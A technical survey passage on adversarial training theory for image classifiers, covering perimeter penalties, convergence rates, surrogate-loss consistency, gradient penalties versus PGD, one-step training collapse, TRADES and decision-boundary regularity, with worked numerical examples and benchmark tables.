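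Their theorem allows densities with jumps, and at a jump the weight depends on which way the boundary faces. Suppose class 1 has density ½ just to the left of 0 and class 0 has density ½ just to the right. The region to the left of 0 classifies everything correctly and has a perimeter of ½ + ½ = 1. Shifting its boundary to the right by slightly more than ε leaves no class-1 inputs in the inner strip, so the perimeter drops to ½. The shift shrinks with ε, so the limiting perimeter at 0 is ½.

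This shift does not reduce the robust risk, since it mislabels a mass of about ε/2, which is as much as it saves on the penalty. That is probably why the result on adversarial training itself needs an additional "source condition", a mild regularity assumption about the Bayes classifier. Under this condition, optimal robust regions have a subsequence that converges to a Bayes classifier with the smallest weighted perimeter. A very small budget thus works as a tie-breaker among the classifiers with the lowest clean risk. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) extends this selection result to two-layer networks.

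If there is only one Bayes classifier, the perimeter isn't needed to choose among several, but it still matters how quickly the robust regions approach that classifier. Bungert and Stinson measure the difference between two regions by volume, so a long thin spike adds little to it. Morris and Murray (2024), in *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, use the Hausdorff distance, the furthest that any point of one region lies from the other, and prove that this also goes to zero. Under further assumptions, they obtain a rate of ε^(1/(d+2)) for inputs with d coordinates. With d = 100 and ε = 0.01, this is about 0.96, so the bound is of little use.

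*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) removed the dimension d from the exponent. Within any bounded area, the distance is at most a constant times ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and a constant times √ε if it may have corners. The theorem requires the gap between the two class densities to grow at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. In the smooth case, the constant grows in proportion to d if the other properties of the data stay fixed.

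The smooth rate is easy to derive on a line. The robust risk of the region (t, ∞) is ρ₀((t − ε, ∞)) + ρ₁((−∞, t + ε)). At the best t, the derivative of this risk is zero, so the density of class 0 at t − ε equals the density of class 1 at t + ε. Suppose that at the Bayes threshold, where the two densities are equal, the density of class 0 has slope −1 and that of class 1 has slope 3. Then, to first order in ε, the best threshold is ε/2 to the left of the Bayes threshold, where the combined density is lower.

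A similar estimate explains the square root. Cutting off a corner of the Bayes region to a depth h shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to h, which reduces the penalty by about εh. The cut mislabels an area of order h², where the density gap is of order h, so it raises the classification error by about h³. The cut therefore lowers the total loss until h is about √ε.

These rates are for a known data distribution. For a finite sample, Morris and colleagues prove the same rates with high probability, but the number of examples they require grows like ε^(−Cd), with C between 1.5 and 3. With C = 2, ε = 0.1 and only two coordinates, this is 10,000 examples, and for images it is far more than any dataset could contain. The rates therefore describe an ideal classifier more than any that training could find.

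### Random walks in place of the supremum

The total variation above still contains a supremum. Bungert and Schmitt rewrite this total variation as a maximum of expressions that are linear in u. For a continuous u, the highest value within ε of x equals the highest average of u over any probability distribution on that neighbourhood. Choosing one distribution for each x defines a random walk, which takes a single step of length at most ε from wherever it starts. With one walk for each class, TV_ε(u) is the maximum over both walks of

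The penalty is (1/ε) { ∫ [m(x) − u(x)] dρ₀(x) + ∫ [u(x) − m(x)] dρ₁(x) }, where m(x) is the mean of u after a step from x.

An ordinary attack is a walk that always steps from x to one point. Allowing the step to be random helps when several points are equally bad. Suppose a class-0 input x has two worst perturbations, p and q. A walk that steps to p with probability θ and to q otherwise is optimal for every θ. Each θ yields a subgradient, which replaces the gradient at a kink of a convex function. It puts weight θ on p, 1 − θ on q and −1 on x, all multiplied by the mass at x and divided by ε. Bungert and Schmitt characterise all the subgradients of TV_ε in this way, without assuming the unique worst perturbation that Danskin's theorem requires.

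The convex relaxation becomes a minimum over u of a maximum over walks, which is an attractive form for algorithms. The objective is linear in the walks for fixed u and convex in u for fixed walks. Image denoising with the classical total variation has the same structure, and existing algorithms for it update the two variables in turn instead of differentiating through a supremum. Bungert and Schmitt expect the same idea to apply to adversarial training, but have not yet turned it into an algorithm. Such an algorithm would still need a way to represent u, since a grid over the space of images is far too large and a neural network loses the convexity. The theory is also more complicated if u may be discontinuous, as a classifier's output is, because then usually no walk attains the maximum.

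### A softer perimeter

Adversarial training counts the full loss for an input even if only one perturbation in a million causes an error. In 2022 Robey and co-authors proposed probabilistically robust learning, which ignores such rare perturbations. It draws perturbations at random, for example uniformly from the ball of radius ε around x, and disregards the fraction p with the highest loss. For the 0–1 loss, a class-0 input counts as an error only if the randomly perturbed input lies in A with probability greater than p.

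Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2026), in *It Begins with a Boundary*, found a flaw in this definition. If A contains x but covers less than a share p of x's neighbourhood, as when a thin spike of A reaches a training point, the classifier mislabels x but incurs no loss. The resulting risk can be lower than the clean risk, so it is not the clean risk plus a penalty.

Their repair restores that form by counting an input as an error if the classifier mislabels it, or if the classifier labels it correctly but more than a share p of its perturbations cross the boundary. The second group plays the role of the strips in Per_ε. More generally, they give each correctly classified input a penalty Ψ(s), where s is the share of its perturbations that get the wrong label. The hard cutoff sets Ψ(s) to 1 when s > p and to 0 otherwise. A gentler choice is Ψ(s) = min(s/p, 1), which rises linearly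 until s = p.

We can compare these definitions in the interval example by adding the sliver (0.5, 0.51), where all inputs belong to class 0, to the region (1.5, ∞). We set p = 0.1 and draw perturbations uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1. The sliver then fills at most 5% of any input's neighbourhood.

| Objective | Increase caused by the sliver |
|---|---|
| Clean risk | 0.0025 |
| Adversarial training | 0.0525 |
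| Probabilistic, original | 0 |
| Probabilistic, repaired, hard cutoff | 0.0025 |
| Probabilistic, repaired, Ψ(s) = min(s/p, 1) | 0.0263 |

Under the hard cutoff, the repaired objective penalises the mislabelled inputs but not their neighbours. The gentler Ψ also penalises the neighbours, by up to half the full loss, since 5% is half of p.

The theory is also stronger for concave functions such as min(s/p, 1). If a concave Ψ never decreases and Ψ(0) = 0, the penalty is submodular and an optimal region exists. For the hard cutoff, the paper proves existence only among functions with values between 0 and 1. The function min(s/p, 1) corresponds to a relaxation that Robey and co-authors had introduced to make the computation easier.

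With this Ψ, the lowest repaired risk approaches the lowest adversarial risk as p goes to zero. The optimal regions also converge if, roughly, the random perturbations can reach all the data near each input. As p grows, s/p goes to zero and only the clean risk remains. So p interpolates between ordinary and adversarial training, as the original proposal intended.

### Why a convex loss can miss the robust optimum

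Gradient-based training cannot minimise the 0–1 loss, whose gradient is zero wherever it exists. It instead minimises a surrogate, such as the hinge loss of a real-valued function f, and the classifier predicts label 1 where f is positive. A surrogate is consistent if any sequence of functions that brings the surrogate risk to its minimum also brings the error rate to its minimum. In ordinary training, a convex surrogate is consistent if its derivative at zero is negative. Meunier and colleagues showed in 2022 that, in adversarial training, no convex surrogate is consistent for every data distribution. In their counterexample, both classes have the same uniform distribution on a ball of radius ε.

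The interval example fails for the same reason. Let f be −1 below 0.9 and +1 above 2.1. In between, for some small s, let f be +s on (1.1, 1.4) and (1.7, 2.1) and −s elsewhere. The adversary cannot cause any hinge loss on class-0 inputs below 0.8 or class-1 inputs above 2.2. The other inputs have a total probability of 0.6, and their worst-case loss is between 1 − s and 1 + s, so the robust hinge risk approaches 0.6 as s shrinks. No function can have a risk below 0.6, because the shift attack described earlier makes the two classes equally likely over a length of 1.2. Their hinge losses add up to at least 2 at every point there, so the risk is at least 2 × 1.2 × 1/4 = 0.6.

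Yet for every positive s, f is positive on (1.1, 1.4) ∪ (1.7, ∞), which gives a robust risk of 0.40 instead of 0.30. Stripes narrower than 0.1 throughout the interval from 0.9 to 2.1 would raise the robust risk to 0.60 without changing the limit of the hinge risk. A function that jumps from −1 to +1 at 1.5 has a robust hinge risk of 0.6, equal to that limit, so the hinge loss does not distinguish the good classifier from the bad ones.

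This is consistent with the exact convex relaxation, which guarantees only that almost every level set of a minimiser is optimal. The relaxation applies here because, with u = (1 + f)/2, the hinge loss on this range is twice the absolute loss. In the example, the usual cut at zero falls inside the narrow band from −s to s. Cutting f at any level between −1 and 1 outside that band gives a single threshold and a robust risk of 0.30.

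How often this happens depends on ties between optimal regions. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, reviews a criterion for data with a density. A convex loss that is consistent in ordinary training is also consistent in adversarial training if and only if the robust optimum is "unique up to degeneracy". This means that any region between two optimal regions, containing their intersection and lying within their union, is also optimal. The interval example violates this condition because the three-boundary region lies between two optimal regions but is not optimal.

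The lowest robust risk equals the highest Bayes risk that an adversary can force by moving inputs by up to ε before seeing the classifier. The optimum is unique up to degeneracy exactly when some optimal attack of this kind leaves no probability mass where the classes are equally likely. If class 0 had a weight of 0.6 and class 1 a weight of 0.4 in the example, class 0 would be more likely throughout the attacked overlap, and the hinge loss would be consistent again. Frank considers failures of consistency rather atypical, which seems fair for failures that depend on exact ties.

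Some nonconvex losses avoid the problem for every distribution. The condition is that the average of the loss at margins +α and −α can be less than the loss at margin 0, which is impossible for a convex loss. The ramp loss, a hinge loss capped at 1, meets this condition. An output near zero has a loss of about 1 whichever label is correct, while a confident output has a loss of 1 for one label and 0 for the other. In the example, the striped functions have a robust ramp risk of about 0.6, and a confident single threshold has 0.30. However, the ramp loss is flat for badly misclassified inputs, so its gradient there is zero and doesn't help correct them.

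Frank's own results bound the excess robust error (the amount by which the robust error exceeds its minimum) by a multiple of the excess robust surrogate risk. For the ramp loss, the multiple is 2 for every distribution. No convex loss has a bound that holds for every distribution. For the hinge loss, the multiple is 1/(2α) if the probability of class 1 under an optimal attack differs from ½ by at least α at almost every input. In the interval example, this is 5 with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 (α = 0.1) and 50 with weights of 0.51 and 0.49 (α = 0.01).

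## Can the penalty replace the search for attacks during training?

Adversarial training is slow because it searches for a new attack on every example at every update. With K steps of PGD, the network runs forwards and backwards K extra times before each weight update, so the usual estimate is that training takes about K times as long. The real factor is often smaller. In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, Johnson and Rim (2026) timed PGD training on a small network for handwritten digits. An epoch (one pass through the training data) took about 5.4 + 2.65K seconds. With 40 steps, training still took about 20 times as long as ordinary training.

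In the small-budget formula for neural networks, the penalty is roughly ε times the size of the input gradient. This suggests that training could compute that gradient and penalise it directly instead of searching for attacks.

### One update with each method

With a maximum-norm budget, an update with PGD works like this:

1. Start from a random δ within the budget and improve it with K PGD steps, each of which backpropagates the loss to the input.
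2. Run the network on x + δ, backpropagate to the weights and update them.

An update with a gradient penalty replaces the K steps with a single gradient calculation:

1. Run the network on the clean x and backpropagate the loss to the input, which gives g.
2. Add ε‖g‖₁ to the clean loss.
3. Backpropagate the sum to the weights, including through the calculation of g, and update them.

Step 3 is double backpropagation, which is slow for large networks. Finlay and Oberman avoid it by moving the input a short distance h along the unit vector d = g/‖g‖₂ and using

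[(ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x)) / h]²

as an estimate of the squared gradient length. If the loss rises from 0.500 to 0.503 over h = 0.01, the estimated slope is 0.3 and the estimate is 0.09. They hold d fixed, so one ordinary backward pass then gives the weight gradient. On CIFAR-10 networks this was about 50% faster than double backpropagation.

The estimate uses the loss's rise over a short distance instead of its slope at a point, so the penalty also discourages the loss from bending upwards close to the data. But it only covers a tiny neighbourhood. In the maximum-norm version, h = 0.01 moves each pixel value by less than 0.0002, while the attacks in the experiments move it by up to 0.03.

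### The early experiments

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, revived Drucker and LeCun's penalty as a defence. They added λ times the squared Euclidean length of the input gradient to the loss of a small convolutional network, and tested it on handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers and letters in various fonts. Their main test was the one-step sign attack. The penalised networks were the most robust to examples made to fool other models when the budget was large, but adversarial training was sometimes slightly better at budgets up to 0.3, the budget used in its training. The penalised networks seemed vulnerable to attacks on their own gradients. The adversarial training used only one-step attacks, so we can't tell from this experiment how the penalty compares with PGD training.

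Finlay and Oberman made that comparison on CIFAR-10, with a penalty on the squared sum of absolute gradients. They attacked 1,000 images with PGD and three other methods, and used the result of the most effective attack on each image.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 2/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 |
| PGD, 7 steps, ε = 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 |
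| PGD, 7 steps, ε = 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 |

The paper reports that adversarial training has an advantage of about 5 percentage points. Under attacks of size 8/255, that figure fits the lead of the model trained against 2/255 attacks, but the model trained against 8/255 attacks leads by 12.7 points. The penalised network is 7.3 points more accurate than the latter model on clean images, so neither is better both on clean images and under attack. The paper also reports that a penalised network beat the adversarially trained ones under Euclidean attacks. However, the adversarially trained networks had been trained against maximum-norm attacks, and the penalised network had the highest clean error of all.

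On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the penalty raised training time from 20 to 34 hours. Under attacks of 2/255, the network trained with the penalty had the correct class among its top five guesses 47% of the time, compared with 10% after ordinary training. At 8/255, the figure was 4%. Finlay and Oberman did not have the computing time to train a PGD model for comparison.

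The curvature penalty of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues and the local-linearity penalty of Qin and colleagues date from the same years. Both need derivatives beyond those of ordinary training, and Johnson and Rim say they avoid some, but not all, of the computation that multi-step PGD requires.

### What a small gradient can hide

The main objection to gradient penalties is that a network can have a small gradient at the data and still be easy to fool with nearby inputs. Attacks that follow the gradient then fail, and the network looks robust when it isn't, a problem called gradient masking.

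Rescaling the outputs can shrink the gradients without making the network more robust. Suppose the loss is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right class, so the network is correct when the loss is negative. If the loss at x is −2 and rises with slope 4, the adversary has to move x by 0.5 to cause a mistake. Dividing all the scores by 10 gives a loss of −0.2 and a slope of 0.4, but the distance is still 0.5. Finlay and Oberman's robustness condition accounts for this because it requires a clean loss well below the point of error as well as a small gradient. Including the clean loss in the training objective helps because it rewards confident correct answers.

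High confidence can also make a network's loss gradient useless to an attack. In defensive distillation, a network trains with its scores divided by a large number, 50 in Ross and Doshi-Velez's tests, and drops the division afterwards. The scores are then so large that the predicted probabilities are almost exactly 0 or 1, and the loss gradient rounds to zero, so on MNIST the one-step attack usually returned the original image. When Ross and Doshi-Velez used perturbations from other models instead, the network no longer appeared robust.

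A kink close to the data has the same effect, and training on a gradient penalty may encourage one, as noted earlier.

For this reason, an evaluation needs attacks that do not depend on the quantity minimised in training. Johnson and Rim mention a survey of defences from a single conference, most of which relied on hidden gradients. The usual test today is AutoAttack, a fixed set of different attacks with no settings to tune. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes it as a response to these inflated results. Square, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients. The choice of attack can matter a lot even for an undefended network. Johnson and Rim ran PGD 20 times with 1,000 steps each on an ordinary digit classifier and fooled it on 9.8% of images, while AutoAttack fooled it on 28.0% at the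 same budget.

Transferred attacks, which use adversarial examples made on a different network, are another useful check. If they work better than a direct attack, the direct attack is probably missing adversarial examples. AutoAttack can still miss some, so the robust accuracies below are upper bounds.

### Smooth activations on ImageNet

Gradient penalties had a poor record on large datasets until Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, tried them on a modern architecture. They started from a Swin Transformer, an image classifier already trained on ImageNet, and trained it for 100 epochs on

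0.8 × clean loss + 1.2 × ε‖g‖₁, with ε = 4/255.

The network was trained only on clean images, and ε was rescaled to match the normalised pixel values. The comparison model started from the same kind of checkpoint and was trained with three-step PGD at 4/255. Robust accuracies were measured with AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Passes per batch | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
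| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2 | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% | 5 | 1.85 |
| PGD, 3 steps | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% | 8 | 2.94 |

The penalty achieves 92% of the robust accuracy of PGD training with 63% of the computation. Raising the penalty weight to 1.4 and lowering the clean loss weight to 0.6 increased robust accuracy at 4/255 to 52.5% but reduced clean accuracy to about 76%. The small gaps at 1/255 and 2/255 may understate the penalty's disadvantage, because a PGD model trained for those budgets would probably do better there.

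The result does not look like masking. Adversarial examples transferred from the PGD model left the penalised network with 63.6% accuracy, while a direct 100-step PGD attack left it with 54%. Doubling the iterations in most of AutoAttack's components raised AutoAttack's success rate by only 0.02 percentage points.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute their success mainly to smooth activation functions. They replaced the ReLU units of a ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, with GELU units, which look like ReLU with the kink rounded off:

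| ResNet-50 training | Units | Clean | Robust at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| Gradient penalty | GELU | 60.3% | 30.0% |
| PGD, 3 steps | ReLU | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| PGD, 3 steps | GELU | 59.3% | 32.6% |

Minimising a gradient penalty by gradient descent requires second derivatives, which describe how the input gradient changes, and in a ReLU network that gradient changes in jumps. Adversarial training doesn't need these second derivatives, so the choice of activation function barely affects it. The penalty can still work with ReLU, as it did in Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 networks with their finite-difference estimate. Training with the penalty also required an adaptive optimiser such as Adam and a very low initial learning rate, without which performance collapsed even in smooth networks.

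The remaining gap in the experiment arises away from the clean images. On clean test images, the penalised and PGD-trained transformers have the same average Euclidean gradient length, 0.31, and almost the same curvature. Along the path of an attack, however, both grow faster in the penalised network. So the objection about nearby vulnerability holds here in a mild form, because the penalty controls the slope at the images themselves better than the slope further out. Training the PGD-trained network for one more epoch with the gradient penalised at adversarial images instead gave 56.5% robust accuracy, slightly above PGD alone, but finding those images requires the search again.

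### When one-step training collapses

Training can also shorten the search instead of dropping it. Each PGD step adds two passes to the count above, so one-step training needs four, fewer than the gradient penalty. If the loss were exactly linear within the budget, the one-step sign attack would also find the true worst case.

One-step training often fails suddenly through the catastrophic overfitting mentioned earlier. Within a few epochs, accuracy against PGD drops to nearly zero while accuracy against the one-step attack rises, sometimes above clean accuracy. In Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' transformer, the collapse began after epoch 43. At epoch 57 the network had 52% accuracy against the one-step attack but only 10% against PGD with 100 steps. Training with the gradient penalty did not collapse.

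In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to the fixed size of the step. The attack always lands at the same distance from the image, so the network can lower the loss there while leaving a peak closer to the image. In one of their collapsed networks, accuracy under the one-step attack was low at 2/255 and high again at 6/255. Training itself has produced gradient masking, since the one-step attack no longer finds the examples that fool the network.

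Starting the attack from a random point helps, but it did not save the transformer above, which used random starts. Another remedy is gradient alignment, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed in 2020. It adds a penalty on the angle between the input gradient at x and at a random point x + η within the budget:

1 − cos(∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η)).

If the gradients are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the cosine is 0.6 and the penalty is 0.4. The penalty is zero for a linear loss, and it stays at zero if the gradient grows tenfold without changing direction, so it doesn't make the network less sensitive by itself. It is meant to keep the loss close enough to linear for a one-step attack to work, and training on that attack's examples then makes the network less sensitive. The penalty requires a second input gradient and another round of double backpropagation.

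SORA, a method by Teymourian and colleagues, gets similar information with little extra computation. Updating the weights already requires a backward pass on the attacked image, and extending that pass by one layer gives the input gradient g′ at that image. SORA compares g′ with the gradient g that produced the attack through the ratio sign(g)·g′ / ‖g‖₁, which is 1 when the loss is linear. It keeps a running average v of this ratio and limits the next step to the smaller of 0.02/(1 − v) and twice the budget. With a budget of 8/255 and v = 0.5, the limit is 0.04, while twice the budget is 0.063. For each pixel value, SORA then draws a different step between zero and the limit, so that the network cannot adapt to one distance.

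Many one-step methods fail on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, with a budget of 8/255. SORA reached 35.5% accuracy there under AutoAttack, while N-FGSM, which relies on stronger random noise, reached 1.9%. The gap was much smaller on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where SORA reached 18.6% and N-FGSM reached 15.5%. Methods that penalise nonlinearity directly also stayed robust on the medical images in some cases, but needed considerably more time or memory.

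SORA used one set of hyperparameters throughout, and each competitor used the best configuration from earlier work, so part of the difference may come from tuning. Differences in architecture, training schedule and extra data also make results hard to compare across this literature. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) tests more than twenty fast methods with all of these held fixed.

### TRADES, a penalty that still needs a search

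TRADES, the training method from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, has an explicit penalty but keeps the search. It minimises

ℓ(f(x), y) + β · sup KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ)),

with the supremum over all δ within the budget. Here f(x) stands for the predicted class probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero only when they are equal. PGD has to find the δ that changes the prediction most, so an update costs about as much as in ordinary adversarial training.

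The TRADES penalty differs from P_ε in more than its weight, because it ignores the correct label. Suppose there are two classes and the network gives the correct one a probability of only 0.1. An adversary can lower this to 0.02 or raise it to 0.4. P_ε counts only the fall, which increases the cross-entropy loss by ln(0.1/0.02), or 1.61. The TRADES divergence is 0.08 for the fall and 0.23 for the rise, so TRADES penalises the network for the rise, even though it moves the prediction towards the right answer. This makes sense if the aim is a stable prediction, with the clean loss used to make that prediction correct.

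The two penalties also behave differently at small budgets. If the probability of the correct class can fall from 0.9 to 0.89, the loss rises by 0.011 and the divergence is 0.0005. If it can fall to 0.88, the loss rises by 0.022 and the divergence is 0.0020. Doubling the change doubles P_ε but quadruples the TRADES penalty, so the TRADES penalty is closer to a squared slope. The divergence also has zero gradient at δ = 0, so the search must start from a slightly shifted input.

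### A penalty without input derivatives

Unlike all the methods so far, Johnson and Rim's penalty never differentiates with respect to the input. When the ReLUs of a layer turn (3, −2) into (3, 0), they in effect add (0, 2). The method passes this added part through the remaining layers with the ReLUs left out, which gives one vector φ in output space for each ReLU layer. The penalty is the sum over layers of the loss of f(x) + γφ, measured against the network's own prediction at x, with γ drawn at random between −1 and 1. It is small if adding γφ does not change the prediction.

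The same calculation, run backwards to the input, should give the directions in which the network is most sensitive. Johnson and Rim's digit classifier has only seven such directions among 784 pixels. When they removed these directions from AutoAttack's perturbations, the attack's success rate fell from 28.0% to 9.2%. Removing seven random directions reduced it only to 25.4%.

An epoch with the penalty took 12.7 seconds, as long as an epoch of training with 2.8 PGD steps would take. An epoch with 40 steps would take 8.7 times as long. The table gives accuracy on MNIST under AutoAttack. A budget of 0.01 allows a perturbation with 1% of the image's Euclidean length.

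| Relative budget | Ordinary | Johnson and Rim's penalty | PGD, 3 steps | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 99.10% | 99.20% | 99.17% | 99.16% |
| 0.020 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| 0.075 | 88.40% | 94.94% | 96.15% | 96.64% |
| 0.150 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |

The penalty matches 40-step training up to a budget of 0.012 and three-step training up to 0.020. This is weak evidence of equal robustness, because at 0.012 even the undefended network trails by only ten of the 10,000 test images. At 0.075, the budget used to train the PGD models, the penalty recovers most, but not all, of the lost accuracy. Under maximum-norm attacks of 0.15, its accuracy is 12.6%, against 47.8% for 40-step training.

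Johnson and Rim expect the decline because their directions describe the network only near the clean image, while PGD can follow the loss across many kinks. The directions also ignore the label, so they show where the output changes fastest, not where the nearest misclassification is. Johnson and Rim trained from 25 random initialisations and kept the model with the best validation accuracy, and the time per epoch does not include this extra computation. They tested the method only on MNIST and do not claim that it works on larger images.

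## Does the penalty make the learned function smoother?

People often describe adversarially trained networks as "smoother", which can mean four different things:

| Meaning of smoother | Does the robustness penalty control it? |
|---|---|
| Smaller average slope near the data | Approximately, if ε is small |
| Smaller Lipschitz constant | No |
| Lower curvature | Only weakly, through a term proportional to ε² |
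| More regular decision boundary | For arbitrary regions and a Euclidean budget, at least one optimal region has a regular boundary |

The first row comes from the small-budget formula, in which the penalty is ε times the average size of the input gradient of the loss. For larger budgets, the penalty measures how much the loss can rise within a distance ε, which may depend little on the slope at a point. For example, adding the ripple 0.001 sin(1000x) to a function changes its values by at most 0.001. With absolute loss, the penalty therefore changes by at most 0.002, although the ripple's slope reaches 1 and its second derivative reaches 1,000.

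### A step between two classes

Suppose all class-0 inputs are at −1 on a line, all class-1 inputs are at 1, and ε = 0.5. Let f jump from 0 to 1 at the origin. The adversary can move the class-0 inputs no further right than −0.5 and the class-1 inputs no further left than 0.5. Since f is constant on each range, the penalty is zero for any loss. But f rises by 1 over an arbitrarily short distance, so its Lipschitz constant is infinite.

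With absolute loss, a gentler function can even have a larger penalty:

| Shape of f | Lipschitz constant | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Jump at 0 | infinite | 0 |
| Straight rise from −0.5 to 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Straight rise from −1 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Any function that fits both labels must rise by 1 over a distance of 2, so 0.5 is the smallest possible Lipschitz constant. The function that achieves it starts to rise at the data, where the adversary can change the output by perturbing the input.

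The result is much the same when the adversary can shift the whole distribution. The order-1 Wasserstein penalty can equal ε times the Lipschitz constant, but here it is at most ε, because an input must move a distance of 1 to cross the jump, and crossing it raises the loss by only 1.

The output of a network with continuous activations is continuous, but it can still change steeply between classes. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) notes that a robustly trained network can have a much smaller Lipschitz constant near the data than over the whole input space.

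### Separated classes allow a gentle slope

Robustness does not require a steep function, at least if the classes are well separated. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, consider classes that are at least 2r apart. For two classes, they use the function

f(x) = (distance from x to class 0 − distance from x to class 1) / (2r),

and predict class 1 where f is positive. Moving x by a distance t changes each of the two distances by at most t, so it changes f by at most t/r. At a class-1 input, the distance to class 1 is zero and the distance to class 0 is at least 2r, so f is at least 1. An adversary therefore has to move the input by at least r to bring f down to zero. The same argument works for class 0, so the classifier makes no errors at any budget below r, and its slope never exceeds 1/r. In the example above, r is 1 and f(x) = x between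 the classes.

To see whether real images meet the condition, Yang and colleagues measured the maximum-norm distance between the closest training images from different classes, with pixel values from 0 to 1:

| Dataset | Usual attack budget | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

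The researchers left out a handful of duplicates and very noisy images from the last two datasets. Every distance between images of different classes is more than twice the perturbation budget, as the theorem requires. A larger sample could contain closer pairs, but the test images were also far from training images of other classes. The theorem shows only that a smooth, robust function exists. Computing it requires knowing where each class lies, and training may find a different function.

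Yang and colleagues also measured the local slope of trained networks. For each test image, they searched within the budget for the perturbation with the largest ratio of output change to input change. They then averaged these ratios across images. Robust accuracy in the table is accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack.

| Training | CIFAR-10: slope | CIFAR-10: robust accuracy | Restricted ImageNet: slope | Restricted ImageNet: robust accuracy |
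|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 426 | 0.0% | 32,229 | 7.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 29 | 21.3% | 887 | 62.1% |
| Local-linearity penalty | 95 | 22.1% | 4,796 | 52.6% |
| Adversarial training | 26 | 43.5% | 288 | 82.3% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 28 | 43.7% | 2,145 | 79.9% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 13 | 48.6% | 201 | 82.1% |

Adversarial training reduced the local slope by a factor of 16 on CIFAR-10 and 112 on Restricted ImageNet. But a small slope does not guarantee robustness. On CIFAR-10, the gradient penalty gave almost the same slope as adversarial training but only half the robust accuracy. On Restricted ImageNet, the network trained by TRADES with β = 1 was more than twice as steep as the gradient-penalised one but much more robust. One possible reason is that rescaling the outputs changes the slope without changing any prediction.

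The slope also depends on parts of training unrelated to the adversary. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off random units during training. It lowered the slope of the adversarially trained network from 16.5 to 11.7 on SVHN but raised it from 26.2 to 31.6 on CIFAR-10.

### Curvature

For small Euclidean budgets, curvature affects only the second-order part of the penalty. If the loss has slope 1 and a second derivative of 10 along the gradient, a budget of 0.01 gives a first-order term of 0.01 and a second-order term of ½ × 0.01² × 10 = 0.0005. Downward curvature along the gradient makes the second-order term negative and reduces the penalty, so the penalty does not directly discourage it.

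Adversarially trained networks are nevertheless often close to linear within the budget, as the earlier experiments on CIFAR-10 showed. But low curvature can have other causes. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) prove that a larger learning rate in ordinary stochastic gradient descent, with no adversary, leads to lower expected input curvature, measured by the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian. This happens because large learning rates steer training towards weights around which the loss is flat, and a network's sensitivity to its weights limits its sensitivity to its inputs.

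The proof assumes a smooth loss, training that is close to convergence, and a condition on how the layers' activations and weights scale with the learning rate. If these assumptions roughly hold in practice, comparing two networks is weak evidence of the penalty's effect on curvature unless both were trained with the same learning rate.

### The decision boundary

When the classifier can be any region of the input space, the penalty is ε times a kind of boundary length, which suggests that it should remove corners and wiggles. Bungert and colleagues prove that, for every positive Euclidean budget, some region that minimises the robust risk has a boundary that is locally the graph of a C^{1,1/3} function. The result covers finite training sets as well as smooth distributions, and holds even if every Bayes classifier has an irregular boundary.

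"Locally the graph" means that near any boundary point, the axes can be rotated so that the boundary has a single height above each position. In C^{1,1/3}, the 1 means that this height function has a continuous slope, which rules out corners. The 1/3 means that the slope changes by at most a constant times t^{1/3} between points a distance t apart, which is 0.1 times the constant when t = 0.001. If the slope changed by at most a constant times t, the function would be C^{1,1} and have bounded curvature. A C^{1,1/3} function can have unbounded curvature, as the curve y = |x|^{4/3} does at x = 0.

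The proof uses two operations from image processing. Closing a region fills gaps too narrow for a ball of radius ε, and opening it removes parts too thin to contain such a ball. Neither operation raises the robust risk. When closing fills a gap, every class-0 input that the adversary can move into the gap was already within reach of the original region, so the extra area adds no class-0 errors and can only reduce class-1 errors. Opening works the same way with the classes exchanged.

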